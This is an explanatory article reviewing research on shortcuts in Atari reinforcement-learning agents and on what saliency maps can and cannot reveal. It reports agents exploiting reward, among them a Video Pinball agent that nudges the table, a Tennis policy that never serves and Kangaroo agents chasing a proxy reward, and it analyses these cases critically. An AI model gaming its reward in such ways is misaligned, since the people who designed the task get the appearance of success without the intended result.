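# Shortcuts and Spurious Cues in Atari Agents: What Saliency Maps Revealed and What They Missed

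## Atari agents, saliency maps and the three kinds of shortcut

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes over millions of attempts to collect a larger total. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, have been a standard test of such agents for more than a decade, and agents outscore people on many of them. Some of those scores depend on shortcuts, which are any ways of earning reward in training that the designers did not intend.

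Researchers often try to find out what an agent relies on by computing a saliency map (also called a heatmap, importance map or relevance map), an image showing how much each part of the input mattered to the agent's output. Saliency maps have revealed some shortcuts, but they have also looked sensible for agents that were relying on the wrong cues.

### The games and the agents

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software on which most of this research runs. It uses an emulator, a program that imitates the old Atari console, to let an agent play in place of a person. The game screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the joystick and its one button allow 18 actions. The reward at each moment is usually the change in the game's score since the last frame. Bellemare and colleagues chose commercial games partly because outsiders had written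 them, so no researcher could have shaped a game to suit a favourite method. It also means that nobody had checked the rules against a player that could keep trying indefinitely and had no information about the game's intended goal.

Although the games are old, researchers still use them as a benchmark. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the best results so far on ten of the most difficult games, compared with other agents that learn from a single stream of play.

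A typical agent is a neural network that maps a few recent frames to an action. The best-known design is the deep Q-network, or DQN, of 2015. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained agents of this type and describe the setup in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The input is the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four frames are better than one because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs one number for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest number and holds it for four frames before choosing again.

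Two terms recur throughout this literature. The policy is the rule that takes the agent from what is on the screen to an action, or to a probability for each action. The value estimate is a forecast of how much reward to expect. In its action-by-action form it is

q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where s is the present situation, a the action under consideration, R₁, R₂ and so on the rewards that follow, E the average over whatever may happen, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A DQN computes only these values, and its policy is simply to pick the largest. Other agents have separate outputs for the two. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents with an "actor", which gives the policy, and a "critic", which gives a single value V for the situation as a whole. Those agents see one frame at a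 time and carry a memory forward instead of looking at four frames together.

### What a score leaves out

This arrangement does not specify how the agent should earn points. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. Many agents do not train on the real score either. DQN, for example, keeps only the sign of each reward, so events worth ten points and a thousand points both count as +1.

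The same paper demonstrates how little a score can mean. The original environment was deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues used an algorithm they call the Brute, which stores the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. It does not learn how to respond to a situation it has not met. They then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. The average scores were as follows.

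| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN, so a ranking by score alone would have favored the agent that was replaying a memorized sequence of actions. Adding sticky actions, a slight disturbance, was enough to put DQN ahead.

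DQN's steadiness under sticky actions rules out only one shortcut, dependence on an exactly repeatable game. An agent that relied on an irrelevant feature of the screen would still pass this test, because sticky actions don't alter the screen. To find that kind of dependence, researchers need to know which parts of the screen the agent uses, and saliency maps are meant to show this.

### Three ways to compute a saliency map

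*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts saliency methods into three families: gradients, perturbations, and layer-wise relevance propagation. Each method takes one output of the network, such as the score of the chosen action or the value estimate, and assigns a number to each pixel or patch, but what that number measures differs between methods.

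The oldest method takes the gradient. Write f(x) for the chosen output and xₚ for the brightness of pixel p. The saliency of the pixel is the size of the derivative,

Sₚ = |∂f/∂xₚ|, or its square,

which a computer gets cheaply from the same calculation that trains the network. The question behind it is: if this pixel became slightly brighter or darker, how fast would the output change? That is a question about change, and it is easy to mistake for a question about causes. For a network that detects cars, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the difference as "what makes this image more/less a car?" against "what makes this image a car?". Greydanus and colleagues add a practical complaint. The small change to which the output is most sensitive need not look like anything that could happen in the game, and the resulting maps are often hard to read.

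Their own method belongs to the perturbation family. It blurs a small region of the frame and records how far the output moves. If I is the original frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance, the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

and the saliency of that point is

S = ½ ‖output(I) − output(I′)‖².

The score S measures how much the agent's output depends on the detail in one region of the frame. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, makes the agent less certain where the ball is. Greydanus and colleagues compute S separately for the policy and the value, sampling every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map of an 80-by-80 frame requires 256 altered frames. The policy and value maps often highlight different places, so a statement about what the agent attends to is incomplete unless the reader knows which output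 the map is for.

The formula has some limits. S is never negative, so it shows that the output changed but not in which direction. For the policy, S is computed on the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every raw score would leave the probabilities unchanged, yet S would be large. Blurring a patch of uniform colour changes nothing, so an empty area of the screen gets a saliency of zero even if the agent is responding to its emptiness.

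Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. It treats the output score as a quantity to share out. The neurons in the layer below each receive a share in proportion to what they contributed, those shares pass down to the next layer by the same rule, and so on to the pixels. For neuron i in one layer and the neurons j that it feeds in the layer above, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

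where Rⱼ is the relevance that has already reached neuron j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j, and the lower sum runs over all the neurons k that feed j. A neuron with relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Since each step hands on what it received, the pixel scores add up to the output:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

The question this time is how much of the score each pixel accounts for.

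A simple example shows how much the methods can disagree. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the comparison with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose there are two pixels, with weights 3 and 1 and brightness 0 and 2. The output is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so a gradient map picks out the first. LRP gives the first pixel 0 and the second 2, so it assigns the whole output to the second. Now suppose the "blur" replaces each pixel in turn with the average brightness of the two, which is 1. Changing the first pixel moves the output by 3 and gives S = 4.5, while changing the second moves it by 1 and gives S = 0.5. The blur map also picks out the first pixel because, like the gradient map, it measures what a change would do. All three results are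 correct, since the first pixel is black and contributes nothing now but would change the output a lot if it lit up.

Most of the background in Atari games is black, so it has brightness zero and could never receive any relevance under the plain rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different rule in the lowest layer, one that divides relevance according to the weights alone. That choice is reasonable, but it affects where the map shows relevance. They also compared LRP with the gradient on agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. LRP assigned relevance to the ball and, in well-trained agents, to the gap the agent was opening at the edge of the wall. The gradient maps were brightest around the ball instead of on it, presumably marking where the ball would have to be to change the forecast most.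 They showed no response to the gap, so someone with only the gradient maps would have missed the agent's main strategy.

There is no ground truth for checking a saliency map, and Beylier and colleagues list other known problems, such as sensitivity to the size, colour and edges of objects. Every method also has a more basic limit. As Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a map shows that some element of the input is important but not why.

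### Clever Hans and the horse tag

Papers on this subject often borrow the name of Hans, a horse that seemed to add, divide and tell the date by tapping out answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the first years of the twentieth century. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that people grew tense as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping in response. Von Osten did not know he was giving a signal.

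Critics later said that one test was missing, because Pfungst never managed to produce a wrong answer by deliberately giving the signal at the wrong moment.

That test is easy with an image classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two programs for recognising objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises and weighs local patterns in the picture. They were almost level on horses, with average precision (a standard accuracy measure) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. The network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map was concentrated on a small line of text in the lower left corner that named the source of the photograph.

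About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and it had sat in a popular benchmark for years without anyone remarking on it. This evidence was only suggestive, so the researchers edited the photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. The Fisher vector model correctly did not label a picture of a sports car on a green meadow as a horse, but it did so after the researchers pasted the tag into the corner.

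The edited car picture is stronger evidence than the edited horse picture. A classifier might fail on the horse picture just because the edit disturbed it, although the same edit did not affect the network, which counts against that explanation. It is much harder to explain why the classifier would label a car as a horse unless the tag itself pushes it towards that answer. A single car does not establish how often the model relies on the tag, and only a fifth of the horse pictures had tags, so it must have used other cues too. Many of the remaining horse pictures were from show-jumping events, and in those the maps highlighted the hurdles.

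The researchers used the saliency map to decide where to look, then changed the picture to find out what the tag did. That order is relevant to the Atari cases.

### Exploits, spurious cues and proxy goals

The horse tag is one kind of shortcut. Agents that play games can go wrong in more ways than classifiers because they act as well as recognise. This section separates three kinds of shortcut.

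An exploit is a strategy that uses a quirk of the game's rules or code to score in an unintended way. In Tennis, for example, a player who never serves can never lose a point, and Bellemare and colleagues found that a fixed policy of doing nothing outscored every agent that had learned to play. They had to limit the length of a game, since otherwise it might never end. A trained agent used a more elaborate exploit in Video Pinball, where it nudges the table and leaves the flippers alone. An exploit can be visible in the agent's actions. Anyone who watches the Tennis player for a minute will see that it does not serve, without knowing how the program works. But one game by the Brute might pass for competent play, and a viewer would need to see a second, nearly identical game to become suspicious.

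A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the right action in training only because it happens to correlate with the feature that matters. The source tag is one example. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found agents that position their paddle based on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. If the cue c and the proper feature z always match in training, an agent that acts on c will make the same moves and get the same score as an agent that acts on z, so we can't tell them apart by watching the ordinary game, however long we watch.

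A saliency map might reveal a shortcut, since it probes one region at a time. But a bright patch on the opponent's paddle could also mean that the agent looks at the opponent in order to shoot past it, as a good player would. Researchers can test which explanation is right with an intervention, a deliberate change to the game or its image, by checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. They can remove the cue, as Pfungst did by hiding the questioner, or make it point to the wrong answer, as with the tag on the car.

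A proxy goal is an aim that earns reward in training, as the intended goal does, but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. An agent may pursue one even if it reads the screen correctly. In Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents tend to stay at the bottom punching monkeys, which earns more reward. A saliency map that highlights a monkey doesn't show which goal an agent is pursuing, because both a climbing agent and a punching agent need to know where the monkeys are. Removing one object from the screen may not distinguish the two goals either, if its absence would disrupt both agents.

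Telling the two goals apart requires a situation in which they conflict, so that pursuing one means giving up the other. In Kangaroo, this conflict arises in ordinary play because punching takes time away from climbing. If the goals never conflict in a training game, researchers have to construct a situation in which they do, and to do that they need some idea beforehand of what the other goal might be.

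Delfosse and colleagues describe goal misalignment as the pursuit of a "side-goal" that agrees with the "target goal" in training but not at test time, and they count the Pong agents as an example. The Pong case fits better as a spurious cue. In the ordinary game, those agents still move to meet the ball and return it, so the fault seems to lie in how they locate it. The distinction determines what to change in a test. For Pong, it is the visibility or movement of the opponent's paddle, and for Kangaroo, it is what the agent stands to gain by climbing.

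## The Pinball agent that nudges the table

In the Atari game Video Pinball, flippers at the bottom of the table knock the ball back up before it drains. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained an agent that scored well without using the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the virtual table instead. The researchers noticed this because, after long training, the saliency maps were bright on a few high-scoring targets and dark on the flippers.

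The agent was a DQN with the usual input of four shrunken grayscale frames. Three layers of the network detected local patterns in the image, and two more combined them to predict the future reward for each action. The agent chose its action at random one time in ten.

For each decision, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the forecast for the chosen action back to the pixels. In the upper layers they followed only positive contributions, so the maps show only what raised the forecast. The lowest layer used a different rule to handle the black background. They then added the maps for the four frames and divided the result by its largest value. Brightness is therefore relative to the brightest spot at that moment, and a dark flipper may still have a little relevance.

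### One game, step by step

At first, most of the relevance is on the ball and on a pipe at the top right of the table that gives points when the ball passes through it. The agent nudges the ball towards this pipe and bounces it through exactly four times. Each pass changes an icon at the bottom of the screen, and relevance falls on these icons as they change. After the fourth pass, the middle icon becomes an X, the screen flashes white, and the agent has an extra ball in reserve, but it cannot earn another until it loses one.

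The relevance then shifts from the icons to a matching pipe at the top left. The agent nudges the ball across and bounces it up and down through that pipe. Each pass scores as much as a pass on the right and also raises a bonus that the game awards when the ball drains. Throughout, the agent nudges the table enough to control the ball but not enough to cause a tilt, the game's penalty for shaking the table too hard.

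In one caption, the researchers describe the reward for the first four passes as a multiplier. But in their longer account, four passes earn an extra ball, which the X marks, and Atari's instructions for the game support this version.

In a recording of about 95 seconds by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the agent spent roughly 30% of the time getting the ball to the right pipe and through it, and about half of the time on the left. The ball then bounced away and the agent had to bring it back under control, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the agent keeps the ball in the left pipe "indefinitely".

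They also call the play "highly strategic", because the agent secures an extra ball before it concentrates on scoring. A network that receives only four frames has no record of earlier passes, so if it really changes its target after the fourth pass, something on the screen must trigger the change. The maps suggest that the icons do, but the score display also changes with every pass, and the researchers report no experiment in which they altered the icons. A simple test would be to draw the X after only one or two passes, much like pasting the horse tag onto a picture of a car. If the icons are the trigger, the agent should then head left.

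### What the map added

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the maps clearly show from a single game that the agent ignores the flippers. They say that someone who only watched the play would find this much harder to see and would need many more games.

The list of actions the agent took is a simpler source of evidence. In Video Pinball, pushing the joystick left or right raises one flipper, and pushing it up raises both. To nudge, the player holds down the red button while pushing the joystick. In the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment, the *Environments* page lists a direction alone and a direction with the button as separate actions. A count of these actions from one game would show how often the agent moved a flipper, without anyone watching the game or computing a map. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not give such a count.

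The count would need some care, because some flipper movements would be random and others would happen while the ball was at the top of the table, too far away for them to affect it. A researcher could count only when the ball was near the flippers, or disable the flippers and see whether the score fell.

Even so, the action record would be better evidence than the map on this point. The flippers stay in one place at the bottom of the table, so an agent could learn when to raise them from the ball's position alone. Its maps might be dark on the flippers even if it used them constantly. The same researchers' Breakout agent depends on its paddle all the time, and the paddle moves, yet early in the game the paddle lit up only briefly, when the ball was falling and close to it.

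What the map explains is also slightly different from the agent's choice. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how far apart the forecasts for the different actions were, using

Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

where q_max and q_min are the highest and lowest forecasts for the same situation. In Breakout, a fully trained agent had a Δq close to zero except when the ball was about to reach the paddle. Suppose that in Pinball a nudge has a forecast of 10.0 and a flipper movement 9.9. The saliency map divides up the whole 10.0, most of which is the value of having the ball near a scoring pipe, whatever the agent does next. The choice between the two actions depends on the remaining 0.1, and the map doesn't single that part out.

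The map was more useful as a prompt for further investigation. The researchers saw the unusual maps first and then inspected the games in which they occurred. Counting flipper movements is easy, but someone has to think of doing it. The map also showed relevance on the icons, which no action record could have shown, although the agent's reliance on them remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the icons.

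### Is nudging cheating?

Lapuschkin and colleagues call the strategy an "abuse" of the game's tilt threshold and list it as a "game loophole". They point out that a few strong shoves on a real table would set off the tilt mechanism and probably end the player's turn.

Their longer discussion is more lenient. They write that the agent plays by the rules and does what its training rewards, but it exploits weak points in the game, which people may regard as cheating because it does not match their idea of how to play. Human players also follow unwritten rules of fair play and can lose friends by breaking them. Such considerations affect an agent only if someone builds them into the reward. They consider the behaviour "certainly fine" for an Atari game, but worry about unexpected strategies in fields such as medicine.

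They apply the same reasoning to the Breakout agent's habit of digging a tunnel through the side of the wall, though elsewhere they praise this as an efficient strategy that human players also use. A category of "cheating" loose enough to include a standard human tactic isn't much help in judging whether an agent has gone wrong.

Atari's instructions support the agent's use of nudging. They describe it as a way to make the ball go in a particular direction and explicitly allow it in the standard one-player game. The limit is the tilt, which stops the current ball from scoring and takes away any extra ball, and the agent stayed within that limit. It also achieved the stated goal of scoring high and keeping the ball in play for a long time. But the instructions also state that the game requires "skillful control of the flippers", so the designers evidently did not expect anyone to play without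 using them.

Skilled human players play much as the agent does. Justin (2021), who ran a high-score contest on a forum for Atari players, banned cheats and hacked versions of the game but chose a setting that permits nudging. When Justin asked for tips, a contestant who had just posted 360,061 points replied, "It's all about the nudge", and recommended the two channels at the top of the board. In *Video Pinball, Bumper Bash, and Midnight Magic (Atari 2600) Reviews*, Indie Gamer Chick describes bouncing the ball through one of the lanes six times in a row just by nudging, and complains that nobody can reasonably aim with the flippers. The reviewer needed several games to get the ball into the right position, while the agent got it there regularly enough to base its whole strategy on it.

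This also affects how to read the claim that the agent performs beyond human level. Such claims usually rest on the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the human world records for 58 Atari games on the same scale and finds a median of about 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow, a later and stronger agent than DQN. The reference player is closer to a beginner than to an expert, so a strategy that looks alien next to the reference player's could still be familiar to experts.

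Nudging by itself is therefore allowed. The loop in the left pipe is a stronger reason to call the strategy an exploit, because the lenient tilt rule lets a player score there repeatedly without using the flippers. The training setup probably encouraged this. DQN's training doesn't take the size of a reward into account, so one pass through a pipe counts as much as hitting the lit target between the lower bumpers, which is worth 1,000 points in the game. An agent trained this way does best by scoring as often as possible. Still, this exploit is mild compared with that of the Tennis agent that never serves.

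Lapuschkin and colleagues predict that the agent might do well only "until the game is updated to prevent excessive nudging". They did not test this, but it is very likely true. However, an agent that relied on the flippers, which nobody objects to, would also fail if an update weakened them. The prediction matters only if designers are more likely to restrict nudging than flippers. That is plausible if nudging is a loophole, but less so if the instructions describe it as a move.

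Researchers could now run a version of the test with *JAXtari* (2026), an Atari environment built to be easy to modify. One of its Video Pinball settings weakens the effect of a nudge, and another removes most of the player's control over the ball's path. A third prevents tilts altogether, which would show whether the agent's restraint depends on the penalty. If it does, an agent trained from scratch with this setting should nudge more.

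### The Breakout agent that stops playing

The same researchers found a different fault in their Breakout agent. When few bricks were left, the agent sometimes lost a ball and then failed to launch the next one. It pressed the fire button, which launches the ball, only if its paddle was roughly in the middle of the screen. Otherwise, the game stood still.

Lapuschkin and colleagues followed one such episode with the random actions switched off. The relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps before the stall, as the agent moved right to intercept the ball. It rose again slightly as the ball went past, then fell to almost nothing. By then the paddle was half hidden at the edge of the screen and could go no further, but the agent kept choosing to move right. The picture stopped changing, and because a network with no memory always produces the same output for the same picture, the agent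 stayed stuck.

They attribute the stall to a lack of experience. The agent had learned early in training to press fire, but it rarely lost a ball when the wall was almost empty, and the behavior did not carry over to that situation. The maps add little to this explanation. The fall in relevance could mean that the network had lost track of the paddle, but half the paddle was out of sight, so there was also less of it to mark. The stall would have been visible without the maps to anyone who watched the agent play with the random actions switched off.

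The random actions made the fault easy to miss. The agent had four actions (left, right, fire and do nothing). If each was equally likely to be picked at random, fire came up on one decision in 40. At four frames per decision and 60 frames per second, the average wait was less than three seconds, so the agent's score would hardly have suffered. Sticky actions would not have helped, because they repeat the previous action, which in this case was a move to the right.

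The stall is another weakness that a good score can hide, in this case because the evaluation included random actions that happened to end it. It isn't a shortcut, since the agent gains nothing by stalling.

### Sorting the maps automatically

A 95-second game of Pinball produced 941 maps, and an image collection can produce many thousands. To avoid inspecting them all by eye, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group.

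The method starts by computing a relevance map for every picture or moment of play. It shrinks each map, for the photographs to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell. It then links each map to the few others that resemble it most. From these links it builds the matrix

L = D − W

where W records which maps have a link and D is a diagonal matrix giving the number of links each map has. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, reveal how many groups there are. Every group with no links to the rest contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero.

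Suppose there are four maps, A, B, C and D, with one link of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real groups are seldom so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins B to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups. SpRAy uses the eigengap to identify the number of groups, after rescaling L so that results for collections of different sizes are comparable. A clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person checks whether any group looks suspicious.

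For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright pictures and tags in wide pictures. In the deep neural network, which had passed the horse test, it found that the relevance for some pictures of aeroplanes was concentrated along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled out wide photographs by copying the pixels at the border. In a photograph of a plane in flight, this produces smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this pattern.

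They checked this by filling out the pictures in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most and plain sky blue least, as expected if the network responded to smooth, sky-coloured edges. On about 4,700 pictures labelled as something else, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, with a larger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves and used the bands as an extra cue.

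The results for the Atari games were more modest. In Breakout, the maps formed two or three groups, including one from the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and one from the end, when the ball was bouncing above it. In Pinball they formed three, one from the approach to the right pipe and two from the loop on the left, with the ball high in one and low in the other. The raw game frames split into many more, smaller groups, so the maps gave a clearer outline of the game. But the researchers already knew about these phases from watching, and SpRAy found no new shortcut in either game.

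The two Pinball groups for a single loop show that one strategy can produce more than one group. The original method counts two maps as similar when they are bright in the same places, which is also why the horse tag produced one group for upright pictures and another for wide ones. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, note that this works well for watermarks and padding, which have fixed positions. For shapes that can appear anywhere in the picture, they propose a similarity measure that ignores position and rotation. In an Atari game, where the ball and many other objects are always moving, the original measure could split a single cue across several groups.

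SpRAy would also be a poor way to discover that an agent ignores its flippers, because it separates maps by their differences and the flippers were dark in all of them.

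## Other shortcuts read from saliency maps, and how few were tested

Greydanus and colleagues used their blur maps to study agents for six Atari games. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the maps were consistent with sensible strategies, such as digging a tunnel through the wall or aiming at one alien at a time. In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, they found what looked like faults.

All six agents had the same design. Four layers detected local patterns in the current frame, and an LSTM, a recurrent layer with 256 units, carried information from earlier frames. Each agent trained for 40 million frames using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which several copies of an agent play at once and update a shared network.

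### The Pong agent's kill shot

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent played against the game's built-in opponent and won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

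While the ball approached and the agent set up its shot, the maps showed saliency on the agent's own paddle and very little on the ball. After the shot, the saliency was entirely on the ball. The researchers reasoned that the agent needs little information from any one frame because the ball and the opponent move deterministically. They inferred instead that it had learned a precise series of actions that almost always wins the point, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent. They also wrote that nobody could have discovered this just by observing the agent's behaviour.

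A simpler possible explanation for the faint saliency on the ball is that the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent's memory still holds information from earlier ones. The ball travels in a straight line between bounces, so an agent that has tracked it for a few frames could predict where it will arrive. Blurring the ball in the latest frame would then change little, even if the agent was following it closely.

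Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Blurring the ball in many consecutive frames would be a better test, since the memory would then hold no recent information about the ball.

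The inference also combines two ideas that need separate tests, namely that the agent exploits a weakness in a fixed opponent and that it has memorised a series of actions. An agent could exploit such a weakness while still responding to the ball on every shot. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, 2019) describes another Pong agent that scores by hitting the ball only once in each round, which suggests that the opponent has a weakness that agents readily find. Such a strategy might fail against a different opponent, but it does not require memorised actions.

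Memorised actions work only if the game is repeatable, and *Pong* may not have been. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the v0 version has sticky actions, and each action lasts for a random two to four frames. A fixed series of actions would soon leave the paddle in the wrong place. The notebook that Greydanus and colleagues released uses v0 of *Breakout* but does not cover *Pong*. If they also used v0 for *Pong*, strict memorisation is unlikely.

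A researcher could test for memorisation by moving the ball slightly mid-rally. An agent replaying a series of actions would miss, while one tracking the ball would adjust. Comparing the agent's actions across several games would also help, so the claim that behaviour cannot reveal memorisation is too strong. The paper reports none of these tests, although Greydanus (2017) released trained agents with the code in *visualize atari*, which would have let other people run them.

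This agent differs from the Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle. Its maps showed little saliency on the opponent while the agent was setting up the shot.

### Three agents that played badly

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to investigate why the agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro never outscored the human baseline. The agents for Pinball and Pong scored well, so the question there was how they did it. An agent that scores poorly may rely on a spurious cue, or it may not have learned the game.

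In Ms. Pac-Man, the player clears a maze of dots while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained agents seemed to use the cleared corridors to infer the player's position. This is a plausible spurious cue because the player is at the end of a freshly cleared path until it turns back through empty corridors. The maps showed little saliency on the player's icon or the ghosts, and the agents did not avoid the ghosts.

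This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. They suggested that the agent could not learn that being caught was bad. Losing a life does mean eating fewer dots later, but that may have little effect on what the agent learns, because these agents used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

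But the reward cannot be the whole explanation. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) trained a different kind of agent on the same game, and their maps highlighted ghosts. They describe the agent staying away from two ghosts in one scene and turning away from another near the last dot. This evidence also comes mostly from saliency maps, and the two agents differed in many ways besides what their maps highlighted.

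In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating blocks of ice to build an igloo and then enters it. The saliency for Greydanus and colleagues' agent was on the goal at the top of the screen, when the agent should have attended to the platform it was about to jump to. In the racing game Enduro, the saliency was on the distant mountains instead of the next car. Greydanus and colleagues write that the agent was "presumably" using the mountains to navigate.

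Yang and colleagues also found saliency on the igloo and the mountains, and interpreted it favourably. In Frostbite, they describe their agent as inspecting the igloo's progress and preparing to enter. In Enduro, they take saliency on the mountains to mean the agent has recognised the time of day. Their maps highlighted ice blocks and cars at other times, so the two papers need not contradict each other. But saliency on the igloo or mountains in a single map is not enough to identify a fault.

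Greydanus and colleagues write that these "distractor objects" prevent the agents from performing well. Poor performance could also explain the attention to distractors, since an agent that has not learned to steer has no reason to attend to the next car. A researcher could test this by training a new agent with the mountains painted over and seeing whether it does better. The researchers also published only the policy maps and left out the value maps, where one might expect the danger from a nearby ghost to appear.

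### The displayed score

Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the Black Box*, suggested that some agents rely on the score on the screen. Breakout has two walls of bricks, worth 448 points each, and the second looks the same as the first except for the score above it. The best agents at the time scored about 450 of a possible 896 points. If an agent had learned to associate the score with particular situations, the second wall would look unfamiliar because the digits had changed.

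As evidence, Zahavy and colleagues present gradient maps of the value estimate that highlight the score digits in several games. The estimate was therefore sensitive to the displayed score, which is reasonable in Breakout, where the score indicates how many bricks are left. The maps do not show that the score affected the agent's choices, because those depend only on the differences between the estimates for different actions, as in Pinball.

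The scores of about 450 fit the hypothesis but have another possible cause. Zahavy and colleagues also found that their agent could get stuck when few bricks were left, bouncing the ball along a fixed path without hitting any. An agent that struggled to finish the first wall would end up with a similar total whether or not it used the displayed score. The team proposed training an agent without the score pixels but did not report doing so.

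*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this kind on Sonic the Hedgehog, a later console game outside the Atari collection. The reward depended on how far Sonic moved to the right. Blur maps highlighted the score and timer in the corner, which change as he progresses. The researchers then trained an agent that could see only this scoreboard, and it reached the same reward on the training levels as their normal agents.

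They also blacked out the scoreboard during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard was therefore enough for an agent to succeed in training, and removing it improved play on new levels by about 10%. The map alone could not have shown either result. The improvement was modest, and the maps had also highlighted clouds and other background objects, which move as the character advances and could serve as similar cues.

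Atrey, Clary and Jensen later changed the displayed score in the Atari game Amidar, in an experiment covered in a later section.

### The time of day in Enduro

Yang and colleagues' agent had a component that assigned weights to different parts of the screen twice for each decision. The researchers call each set of weights a "gaze". Their maps trace the largest weight in each gaze back to the pixels, so they show what made that part of the screen receive the most weight, which is not the same as what determined the action.

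In Enduro, the player must pass a set number of cars each day, and passing more earns nothing until the next day begins. The agent learned to stop driving once it reached the target and to start again shortly before morning, so that it was already moving when the new race began. At that point, one of the gazes was on the sky and mountains. Yang and colleagues concluded that the agent recognised dawn from "the unique colours of the light gray sky and orange mountains".

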